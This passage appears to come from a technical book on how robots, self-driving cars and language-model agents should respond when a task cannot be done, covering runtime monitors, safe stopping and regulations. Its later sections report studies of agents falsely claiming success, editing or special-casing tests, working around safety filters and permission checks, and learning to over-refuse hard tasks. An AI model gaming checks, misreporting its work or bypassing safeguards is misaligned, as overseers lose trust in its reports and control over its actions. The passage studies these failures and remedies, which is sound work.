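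Suppose the inspection should end at minute 14, but the photos keep coming out blurred. The time limit for inspections runs out at minute 20, and the robot correctly reports that the inspection has taken too long. Even if it leaves at once, it has only 10 minutes for a drive that may take 12. The warning might help a technician find the robot afterwards, but it comes too late to guarantee a safe exit. A limit based only on how long inspections usually take can therefore detect an overrun correctly and still fail to protect the robot.

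The latest safe abort time can also change during the task, because the robot's way out gets longer as it drives into the tunnel. If the drive out can take one and a half times as long as the drive in, a robot that turns back after *t* minutes needs up to *t* + 1.5*t* minutes in total. To get out within 30 minutes, it has to turn back by minute 12. A monitor has to keep updating this limit, especially if the robot slows down.

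Planning has to stop before this moment too. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road, needs 35 metres to react and stop. If a stopped truck is 100 metres ahead, the car has (100 − 35) / 20 = 3.25 seconds before it must start reacting. A planner that needs 4 seconds to find a way round the truck will finish too late. The car can still search for a route during those 3.25 seconds, as long as it already has a braking plan and carries it out if the search finds nothing in time.

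Waiting for people to approve a decision also uses up the time left to act. When Apollo 11's first alarm appeared, the lander was roughly 10 kilometres above the Moon, and about half a minute passed before mission control told the crew to continue. Steve Bales, the guidance officer who made the recommendation, had recently taken part in a review of the computer's alarms, which concluded that a landing could continue after a 1202 alarm unless the alarm came too often or the lander left its planned path. At the last alarm, the lander was 770 feet (235 metres) up and descending at 27 feet (8 metres) a second. At that speed it would have reached the surface in about 29 seconds, before another half-minute wait for an answer was over.

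## What should the system do once it knows that it cannot comply?

The only good response for the robot in the flooding tunnel was to leave by minute 18. After most other failures, a robot could try again, switch to another sensor or ask for help, but each option relies on another part of the system still working. If that part has failed too, the response can do more harm than the original failure.

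### Seven responses and what they rely on

| Response | What it relies on | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A temporary cause, and a first attempt that did no damage | A motor keeps pushing against a jammed door and burns out |
| Use another module | A replacement without the same fault | Both units run the same faulty software, as on Ariane 5 |
| Replan | A working planner, a correct map and an up-to-date list of capabilities | The search takes longer than the time left |
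| Deliver part of the directive | A finished part that is useful by itself | The robot closes a valve but can't open the bypass |
| Ask a person | A connection, a free operator and a safe way to wait | Many vehicles ask at once, as in the Waymo stoppage |
| Hand over control | An alert person with working controls | The person was reading and has to take over in the middle of a bend |
| Stop | Working brakes and a safe place to stand | The vehicle is on a railway crossing |

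Retrying is usually the response that uses the fewest resources, but each failed retry is evidence that the next one will fail too. Suppose the robot has taken a blurred photo. There is an 80 per cent chance that the cause is temporary vibration, in which case each new photo has an even chance of being sharp. Otherwise the lens is damaged and no retry will help. The first retry has a 40 per cent chance of success. After three failed retries, the chance that vibration is the cause has dropped to 33 per cent, so a fourth would work only about 17 per cent of the time. A fixed limit of two or three retries is a crude way to account for this.

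A different kind of module can sometimes replace one that failed, such as a camera in place of a laser scanner. Hernández and colleagues built a supervising program for such cases with two nested loops. One controls how the robot's components are set up, and the other controls which functions they perform. If restoring a component doesn't work, the program can look for another design that provides the same function.

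NASA tested a forerunner of this approach in flight in May 1999. Remote Agent, a program that reasoned from models of a spacecraft's parts, took control of the probe Deep Space 1, and engineers simulated three failures. The program reactivated a failed electronics unit, ignored a sensor that was sending false information, and, when a thruster stuck in the "off" position, switched to a way of steering that didn't need it.

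All three recoveries worked, but three days earlier a timing bug had halted Remote Agent itself, and controllers on Earth had to intervene. The test is good evidence that a program can choose between responses to a failure its designers have modelled. The earlier halt shows that the program in charge of recovery also needs a fallback of its own.

The right response also depends on what happens if that response fails. A robot that asks for help needs a default action in case nobody answers, and one that replans needs a safe action ready in case it finds no new plan. That action is often to stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, and even a car may be safer if it keeps moving. If a sensor fails as a 5-metre car drives onto a 10-metre-wide railway crossing at 5 metres per second, the car needs three more seconds to clear the tracks, and stopping at once would leave it in the path of a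 train.

### A simple controller that takes over in time

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the **Simplex architecture** for systems whose best controller is too complicated to trust completely. It has three parts:

- A *complex controller* normally runs the machine and performs well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe.
- A *trusted controller* performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
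- A *monitor* decides which of the two is in control.

The monitor relies on the **recoverable region**, the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe. It must switch to the trusted controller before the machine leaves this region, because afterwards even a perfect one may be too late.

Suppose the inspection robot is driving towards the flooded bay at speed *v*, and the trusted controller can only brake, at a rate *b*. The robot is in the recoverable region if its distance *d* from the water is at least its braking distance, *v*² / (2*b*). If *v* is 1 m/s and *b* is 0.5 m/s², the braking distance is 1 metre.

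If the monitor waited until the robot was 1 metre from the water, the robot would get wet. The complex controller stays in charge until the next check, and the switch itself takes time. If these add up to *T* and the complex controller might accelerate at a rate *a* throughout, the monitor should leave it in charge only while

*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*)

The first two terms give the distance the robot may travel before the trusted controller takes effect, and the last gives the braking distance from its new speed. With *T* = 0.2 seconds and *a* = 1 m/s², the right-hand side is 0.20 + 0.02 + 1.44 = 1.66 metres. A monitor that used the 1-metre limit could let the robot drive 66 centimetres into the water.

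Under this rule, the monitor doesn't need to identify why the complex controller is heading for the water, such as a software bug, a neural network error or a bad map. Engineers can therefore improve or retrain the complex controller without verifying it from scratch each time, as long as the formula's limits on its behaviour still hold.

**Runtime assurance** extends this idea to many kinds of untrusted function, including neural networks. A monitor checks the function while it runs, and a trusted backup takes over when necessary. Some versions choose between several backups or make a small correction to a command instead of replacing the whole controller.

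Two older aircraft designs help explain why such a system needs both a monitor and a backup. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe one in which a monitor disconnects a complex function or marks its output as invalid. This protects the aircraft from wrong output, but assumes that the aircraft can manage without the function. In the other, a backup takes over when the complex function fails. This keeps the function available, but the complex function must detect its own errors, suspend itself and alert the backup. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that the software around a neural network can do this reliably.

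These designs also affect how much work it takes to show that a system is safe. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. A designer who uses a separate monitor may be able to develop the monitor to level A and the complex function only to level C. The advantage shrinks if the monitor must also be complex. A monitor that checks whether an output lies within a range is simple, but one that decides whether a neural network's output is safe in a particular situation may itself be hard to verify.

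Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, adapt Simplex to cars. The classic version assumes that engineers can work out the recoverable region in advance. That is reasonable for a robot near a wall, but traffic contains too many situations to list, and other drivers can change the region at any moment. Törngren and colleagues therefore have the main driving system calculate acceptable limits as it drives. They also add a separate, simpler channel, the "safety supervisor", which can carry out manoeuvres such as making an emergency stop or pulling over.

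If the supervisor fails, the design has the car end its trip safely, even though the main system is still driving well, because the car has lost its backup and a second failure could leave nothing to take over. The two channels must also avoid shared causes of failure. If both used the position estimate that went wrong in the robot example, even a correctly working monitor would calculate the distance to the water from the wrong position and switch too late.

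### Switching back and forth

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. If it did so as soon as the inequality held again, the robot would jerk forward in smaller and smaller steps. Suppose the trusted controller takes over 1.66 metres from the water and brakes. By the time the robot has slowed to 0.8 metres per second, it is 1.30 metres from the water, but the required distance is now only 1.18 metres. The complex controller would already have control again, and it would accelerate towards the water until the monitor switched back to the trusted controller.

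Besides wearing out the motors, such switching can make a machine unstable. Control theorists have constructed examples in which two controllers are each stable alone, but rapid switching between them makes the system's movements grow without limit.

A common remedy is **hysteresis**, which means using a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The monitor might require an extra half metre of distance before returning control. In this example, the trusted controller would then keep control until the robot had slowed to about 0.17 metres per second, but the complex controller would still drive forward again afterwards. A minimum time between switches would slow the cycle but not end it.

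The complex controller still has the same route through the flooded bay, so the monitor should report the takeover to the planner and keep the trusted controller in charge until the planner supplies a different route. If the planner has no other route, the directive may be unachievable. Repeated takeovers at the same place are evidence of this, so the failure report should include them.

A monitor can also be too cautious about returning control. A car that spent every trip under its trusted controller would avoid many dangers but seldom reach its destination. Törngren and colleagues therefore propose, as a design principle, that the supervisor should take over whenever necessary, but only then.

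### Nine metres before the brakes

Each step between a failure and the response takes time, and a fast-moving vehicle travels a long way in that time. If a driverless car's main driving computer fails while the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the trusted controller has to stop the car.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | 300 ms | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
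| Notify the monitor | 50 ms | 0.75 m | 5.25 m |
| Decide on a response | 150 ms | 2.25 m | 7.5 m |
| Switch controllers | 100 ms | 1.5 m | 9 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 3,000 ms | 22.5 m | 31.5 m |

The braking distance is 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres. The car also travels 9 metres before the brakes take effect, so it needs 31.5 metres to stop.

The 300 milliseconds match the longest delay of the heartbeat monitor described earlier. If the designer lets the monitor wait for one more heartbeat to reduce false alarms, the car travels another 1.5 metres. A braking plan prepared in advance could offset that distance by cutting the decision time from 150 milliseconds to 50.

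A budget like this should use the longest time each step can take. If the decision usually takes 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 150, a car that relies on the usual time will occasionally stop 1.5 metres too far on. The slowest cases may also occur together, because a processor overload that delays the heartbeats could delay the decision too.

At 30 metres per second, the same car would travel 18 metres before braking and 108 metres in total. Speed affects stopping distance more than any single delay in the table, so a car whose estimates of its surroundings have become less certain can shorten that distance considerably by slowing down before anything fails.

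The first response has to be automatic because the time budget is too short for a person to approve it. If a remote operator needed 5 seconds to look at the camera view and approve the stop, the car would travel another 75 metres. People can help decide what happens after the car has stopped, or whether it should continue a trip in bad weather.

### A safe place to stop

A vehicle may need to reach a minimal risk condition, the stopped state that Cruise's pullover was meant to achieve, even if nothing is broken. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) gives a definition from the vehicle-engineering body SAE that also covers trips that should not be completed, such as when a car with no faults encounters snow it isn't designed for.

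A system's **operational design domain** is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as particular roads, speeds and kinds of weather. A car approaching the limit of this domain often has more time to respond than one with a failed computer, because it can use the forecast or the map to anticipate the limit. It might leave at the next exit instead of stopping on the motorway.

Törngren and colleagues point out that stopping could be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. A car therefore needs to keep enough driving ability after a failure to reach a safer place to stop. This is demanding, because the car may have to change lanes using only the sensors and computers that still work. After the Cruise crash, moving to the side of the road caused harm, so the system also has to establish that moving is safe.

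In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, though the vote did not bring them into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, to monitor them after sale and to record safety-relevant data.

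The forum approved the same rules under two treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a 1958 agreement with 62 parties allows a vehicle produced in one participating country to be sold in the others without further controls, while the United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

For the 1958 agreement, the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, still calls the text "draft" Regulation No. 185 and gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. It was therefore not in force in October 2026, and the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

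The 1998 agreement works differently. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, explains that the forum establishes the global rules by vote. Each country is then expected to start the process of adopting some or all of them into national law. If it decides it can't, it must explain why in writing. An American manufacturer doesn't have to follow the new rules just because the United States voted for them.

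The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach what they call a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it should get there or exactly where it should end up. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what the vehicle can still do.

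This flexibility makes sense because a car with a failed steering motor can't reach a parking space, but it also leaves much of the safety decision to the manufacturer. The rules distinguish systems that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must take over when asked, from systems that don't. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving their permitted conditions. If the fallback user doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle-security products.

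SAE's *ADS* (2026) also notes that manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach the condition when necessary, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. A fleet that often stopped on railway crossings could therefore have a good record on this measure. The forum's experts have time to close this gap, as they plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

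*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, sets separate performance requirements for driving after a failure, driving at the limits of the operational design domain and reaching a minimal risk condition. National approval authorities or their technical services assess vehicles against these requirements. A later amendment keeps this arrangement and adds requirements for automated valet parking.

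### Who may drop a directive?

A machine may be right to refuse even an order to hand back control. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed a change to the UN rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It concerns vehicles that don't rely on a fallback user. If someone in such a vehicle asks to switch off the automated driving, the system should begin the handover only if it can establish that they are available to drive. Otherwise a drunk or half-asleep passenger could take control of a moving car.

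A system can refuse an action without abandoning the directive behind it. If the planner orders a wheel speed that would tip the inspection robot over, the motor controller should reject that speed. The directive to photograph gauge 7 remains open, because the planner may find a gentler route.

A module should be allowed to refuse an order mainly because it may have little time to decide and may have information that other modules lack. The car in the time budget has 150 milliseconds to decide, and the motor controller may be the only module with a current temperature reading. If the controller had to obey until somebody approved its refusal, the motor could burn out first. Allowing refusal also protects the machine from mistakes higher in the chain of command, including those of a tired operator who keeps repeating an impossible order.

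The argument for requiring a module to escalate is that it has information about its own task but little about the purpose of the directive. The operator may know that a worker can open the door, that another robot is closer, or that a photo an hour late would still be useful. It is also dangerous to let a module shut itself down while others still need it, as units on Ariane 5 did.

These arguments support different rules for different decisions. A module should be able to refuse an unsafe action at once, but it should report the refusal. The planner can look for another way to carry out the directive within its limits. Only the person or module that issued the directive, or somebody with authority over them, should cancel it, extend its deadline or accept a partial result. If nobody answers, the robot can stop working on the directive and go somewhere safe, but its records should show the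 directive as unfinished.

Refusal can also become a way to avoid hard tasks. Suppose a robot receives 60 easy directives, which it completes 99 per cent of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it completes 70 per cent of the time. If it attempts them all, it completes about 87. If it refuses the hard ones, it completes only about 59, but its success rate on the directives it accepts rises from 87 to 99 per cent. Judging the robot by that rate alone would therefore favour refusal, even though it reduces the amount of work done.

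A learned policy can acquire this habit without anybody intending it. Suppose training gives 1 point for success, takes away *c* points for failure and takes away *r* points for refusal. If the chance of success is *p*, attempting the task earns more points on average than refusing when

*p* > (*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 4 and no penalty for refusal, the policy should refuse any task with less than an 80 per cent chance of success. The robot would then refuse all 40 hard directives, although it could complete 28 of them. With a penalty of 1 point for refusal, the threshold falls to 60 per cent and the hard directives are worth attempting. But if the penalty for refusal is 4 points, the same as for failure, the policy gains nothing by refusing even an impossible task.

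It helps to treat refusals according to the evidence behind them, because no single penalty suits them all. A refusal backed by a certificate of unsolvability, or by a measurement showing that the arm is broken, should carry no penalty once another module has checked the evidence. A refusal based on a low estimated chance of success should go to the operator, who can order an attempt if failure would do little harm.

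Operators can also give a sample of the refused orders to a similar robot. If the second robot completes many of them, the first robot's estimates are probably too low, or its training rewards refusal too much. These trials have to stay within the machine's safety limits. An operator might reasonably order another attempt at a blurred photo, but shouldn't be able to switch off the motor's temperature limit to get it.

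## Do AI agents built on language models admit that a task cannot be done?

AI agents built on language models often carry on with an impossible task and deliver something that looks finished. How often they do this varies widely. In one set of tests from 2025, the same model did it in 92 per cent of cases under one set of instructions and in 1 per cent under another. A robot that is penalised too heavily for failure may make the opposite mistake and learn to refuse tasks it could complete.

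### When the worker also writes the report

A **language-model agent** is a program in which a language model completes a task by choosing each step and calling tools that search the web, run code or query a database. It is also modular, since the model, the tools and the memory that holds notes from earlier steps are separate parts. Larger systems add agents for jobs such as planning or checking. Suppose an agent at the chemical plant fetches the inspection robot's gauge readings from a database each day and writes a one-page summary for the operator.

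If the database is offline, the query tool returns an error code, which reports the failure adequately. But the operator reads only the summary, which the language model writes. A sensor's fault flag usually comes from a circuit or program that follows a fixed rule, whereas the agent's account of its work comes from the same model that did the work. That model can produce a plausible, made-up reading as easily as it can state that the reading is missing.

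Training can also reward false reports. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), explains that models may therefore learn to sound overconfident, cheat or trick the grader. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a summary that looks complete and none for one that admits some readings are missing. Even if the grader catches invented readings 70 per cent of the time and gives those summaries nothing, a model that invents readings averages 0.3 points, which is more than it would get for admitting the gap.

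An impossible task can end in at least four ways. In this example, the database has no reading for gauge 7, and the operator has told the agent not to use estimates.

| Outcome | What the agent does | What the operator reads |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Leaves the entry blank | "No reading for gauge 7, database error" |
| Unnoticed failure | Copies gauge 6's reading by mistake | A wrong reading without a warning |
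| False claim of success | Receives the error, then makes up a reading | A reading that supposedly came from the database |
| Forbidden workaround | Estimates the reading from last week's data | An estimate, which the agent may or may not label as one |

The last three can look identical to the operator, but the agent's log may show which one occurred. If the log shows a database error followed by a made-up reading, the agent had the information it needed for an honest report. Researchers often call such a false claim "deception". OpenAI uses the word for any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so it needn't imply a human-like motive. The right remedy depends on which failure occurred, because rewarding honesty can't make an agent report a mistake it hasn't detected.

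### Broken tools and missing images

OpenAI tested what its o3 model and the newer gpt-5-thinking do when something essential is missing. Gpt-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering. One test gave the models broken web-browsing tools, and another gave them questions about charts without the charts. A third gave them coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't remove, such as missing network access. The fourth, AbstentionBench, contains questions that a model should decline to answer, for example because they leave out necessary information.

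| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle: deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Missing charts: deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: questions correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

The newer model did much better on the first three tests, but its training had covered the same kinds of obstacle. On AbstentionBench, which other researchers had built, it improved by only nine percentage points and still answered almost half the questions it should have declined. The model may have learned to recognise certain obstacles without learning to admit failure in general. Or the AbstentionBench questions may be harder to recognise as unanswerable.

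OpenAI also looked for deception in conversations typical of real use. A monitor read each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and flagged about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. On a separate set of conversations, the monitor caught 84 per cent of the deceptive ones, and 81 per cent of its flags were correct. The rates in real use are probably lower than in the tests because most requests are feasible. Some flagged responses involved fairly minor deception, such as leaving out sources that the instructions required.

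An agent's instructions can make it less likely to be honest. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, in a test involving falsified readings, GPT-5 was deceptive in 3 per cent of runs with a weak goal in its instructions and in 21 per cent with a strong one. With the strong goal, its reasoning typically put the goal above its usual policy of honesty. o3 was almost always honest in this test but did worse in others, so one good result doesn't show that a model reports honestly in general.

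### Coding tests that only a workaround can pass

A model can only guess at the answer to a question about a missing chart, but a coding agent can often make a program pass its tests without making the program correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this, using existing programming tasks whose tests a language model had changed to contradict the written specification.

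Suppose the specification implies that a function should return 4 when its input is 2. In the "one-off" version of a task, one test wrongly expects 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5. The instructions forbade the agents to modify the tests and required them to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. A correct program fails these tests, so an agent can pass them only by using a forbidden workaround.

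The benchmark contains 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks from larger software projects, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. Zhong and colleagues tested eight models. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the larger one-off tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the short one-off problems. On the larger conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent.

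The agents used four kinds of workaround:

- They edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it.
- They wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it expected.
- They made the program keep a record, such as a count of its calls, so that it could give different answers to the same input.
- They changed the meaning of "equal". One test required an error code to match two different strings, so GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any string.

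The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the test files read-only would therefore stop most of the workarounds used by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but fewer of those used by GPT-5 and o3.

Agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, the opposite of what we would expect if they cheated mainly because the programming was too difficult. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of the code. A low cheating rate can therefore mean that the agent was honest or that it couldn't find a way to cheat.

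The rate also doesn't distinguish between an agent that tries to cheat and fails and one that explains the contradiction. In the standard set-up, an agent whose submission failed received the test results and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. This is a demanding test of whether an agent resists pressure to pass, but a poor measure of how often it would report a problem if someone were there to receive the report.

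Differences between the tests help to explain why GPT-5's rates were 54 and 76 per cent on ImpossibleBench but 17 per cent in OpenAI's coding test. OpenAI counted misleading answers, while ImpossibleBench counted all successful workarounds, including any that the agent openly described. The obstacles also differed. A model may have learned to admit that it has no network access, and still take a shortcut when one is available.

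### Are the models of 2026 more honest?

Some agents do, at least in their developers' own tests. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for two kinds of impossible task. "Reward hacking" means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Some runs included an instruction not to reward hack.

| Impossible task | Instruction against hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
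|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less often in every row, but it still hacked on one in five coding tasks when told not to. On the screen tasks, the instruction worked well for Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often with it than without it. That increase may be chance, but developers should test such an instruction on each model before relying on it. These rates can't be compared directly with those from ImpossibleBench, because the tasks and instructions differ.

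More recent models have continued to improve in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task, make up inputs or ignore explicit constraints. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something false when the falsehood seems fairly harmless. It also declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

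Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, with the best results yet on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says it had extended its testing to impossible tasks, longer tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but acknowledges that this testing "still has limits".

OpenAI's results are also mixed. Zvi's *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, describes large reductions in two faults, presenting partial answers as complete and fabricating tool results, but an increase in overconfident answers. OpenAI thinks false alarms may have distorted the comparison, but Zvi argues that readers should assume the worst until the company has investigated.

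Training for honesty may also make a model worse in other ways. Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic's model of that name was more honest as an agent but somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. Zvi thinks the weakness probably arose because Anthropic left out some training on such attacks to avoid encouraging dishonesty.

Forbidden workarounds also occur outside tests. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. They were rare, at less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, but that could still mean up to 100 cases in a million outputs, not counting any the monitoring missed.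 A broken permission check is itself a failed module, and an agent that works around it without reporting it leaves the fault in place for the next user.

### Failures that travel between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's false report becomes another's input. Suppose a research agent looks up the price of a replacement valve, but its search tool fails and it makes up a figure of £400. A planning agent adds this figure to the maintenance budget. A checking agent checks only the arithmetic, which is correct, so nobody reports a problem until the invoice arrives.

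Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups, a classification called MAST. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares as about 42 per cent for flawed specifications, 37 per cent for poor coordination between agents and 21 per cent for inadequate checking of the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the data behind MAST as more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven agent frameworks.

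*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same classification and lists how common the individual types are. These six bear most directly on failure reports:

| Type of failure | How common |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions contradict its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| A check wrongly approves a mistake | 9.1% |
| A check is missing or incomplete | 8.2% |
| An agent doesn't ask about something unclear | 6.8% |
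| An agent ignores what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds relevant information | 0.8% |

Inadequate checks are about 20 times as common as withheld information. This suggests that most failures spread because nobody has detected them, and relatively few because an agent has the relevant information and doesn't share it. However, withheld information is harder to recognise, because a reader of the log has to work out what the agent could have reported, so the figure of 0.8 per cent may be too low.

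Better models will probably not solve the whole problem. Cemri and colleagues compare these systems to human organisations, which can fail badly even with capable members if the structure is wrong. Clearer roles and better coordination may not be enough either. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of the study, covering five frameworks and 150 tasks, in which the researchers refined both, but these changes alone were insufficient.

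Adding agents can even suppress a correct report. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which agents debated an answer and pressure to agree silenced a correct minority. It also cites evidence that a single agent with the same tools and information often does as well or better at much lower cost. For the valve, the simplest remedy may be to have one agent both look up the price and plan the budget, so that the search error stays in the same record as the plan.

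*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also points out that designers can't use MAST to predict which failures a particular system is likely to have. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that MAST mainly covers design mistakes and that silent failures occur in addition to these. It mentions a separate catalogue of 63 incidents from real deployments, including endless loops and unlimited retries. These agents neither claimed success nor reported that they were stuck.

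Researchers have begun to look for warning signs in the messages agents exchange. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a classification that helps detect failures early. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same patterns appear in successful discussions, or how many false alarms a monitor for these patterns would raise.

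### Which agent was responsible?

Finding the source of a failure is harder with agents than with sensors. The dependency graphs described earlier trace an alarm back to the earliest module that reports an error, but the research agent sent its £400 in the usual format and reported no error. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a method for attributing failures, notes that errors tend to cascade from agent to agent, particularly in long tasks.

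One approach is to ask which single change would have prevented the failure. The research agent could have prevented the budget error by reporting its broken search tool, and the checking agent could have caught it by comparing the price with the supplier's website. Both answers are correct, so a method that must name one agent can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* therefore allows several labels for the same failure.

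The best evidence in this example is the search tool's error code, which no agent passed on. If a system stores each tool's raw output next to the agents' messages, an investigator can find the first message that doesn't match its source. This won't help if an agent misunderstood a correct result or if the original instructions caused the failure.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

The simplest remedy is to give agents an explicit way to declare a task impossible. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a set phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run at once. On the larger conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

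The wording of the instructions also matters. The figures of 92 and 1 per cent at the start of this section are GPT-5's rates on the short conflicting problems under the loosest and strictest instructions. The loosest instructions were to implement the specification and pass all the tests, which is contradictory when the tests are wrong, while the strictest were to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Under the strictest instructions, o3's rate was still 33 per cent. On the larger tasks, a looser instruction raised GPT-5's rate only from 54 to 66 per cent, so careful wording helps but is far from sufficient.

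An agent that can give up on impossible tasks may also give up on feasible ones. Zhong and colleagues found that performance on the original tasks fell relatively little, but even a small loss can matter when impossible tasks are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tasks are impossible. If cheating on these falls from 54 to 9 per cent, there are 9 fewer false successes. If the agent also gives up on 1 per cent of the 980 feasible tasks, a person has to deal with about 10 unnecessary requests. Letting the agent give up is worthwhile if a false success could put faulty software into use, but not if the mistakes are harmless and staff are scarce.

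### Rewarding an admission

Developers can also change what training rewards. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI created tasks that were partly or completely infeasible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Deceptive answers were 30 to 78 percentage points less common than with o3 in the three tests closest to this training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement.

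A model rewarded for admitting failure on any task may learn to give up too easily, like the robot that refused its hard directives. Developers can avoid this by rewarding admissions only on tasks they know to be infeasible. The model then has to learn to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, and it may do this badly on tasks unlike those in its training.

A model can also ask for permission too readily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* includes a measure of unnecessary requests for confirmation, which the company had found in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. If an agent asks before every step, operators may stop reading its requests, just as they dismiss frequent false alarms.

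### Confessions

Another approach separates the model's report from its answer. In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer as usual and then write a second text, the **confession**, in which it should admit any instruction it broke or shortcut it took. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the approach as an early proof of concept.

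The model keeps the reward for its original answer even if it confesses. Willison (2026) quotes four of the researchers, who compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

Suppose that the answer and the confession can each earn 1 point, that the model has cheated without the grader detecting it, and that a judge recognises a false confession with probability *d*. Then the average rewards are as follows:

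- Cheat and confess: 1 + 1 = 2 points
- Cheat and deny it: 1 + (1 − *d*) = 2 − *d* points
- Fail honestly and report it: 0 + 1 = 1 point

A model that has misbehaved scores higher on average by confessing than by denying it, as long as the judge recognises some false denials. If the judge recognises only three in ten, the model earns 2 points for confessing and an average of 1.7 for denying. In the researchers' tests, models often confessed to misbehaviour that they had concealed in their answers.

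The same sums show that the model earns more by cheating and confessing than by failing honestly, so this reward doesn't discourage cheating. The reward's usefulness depends on what people do with the confession. A developer could use it to find and repair a faulty grader, and an agent system could withhold any result that comes with a confession.

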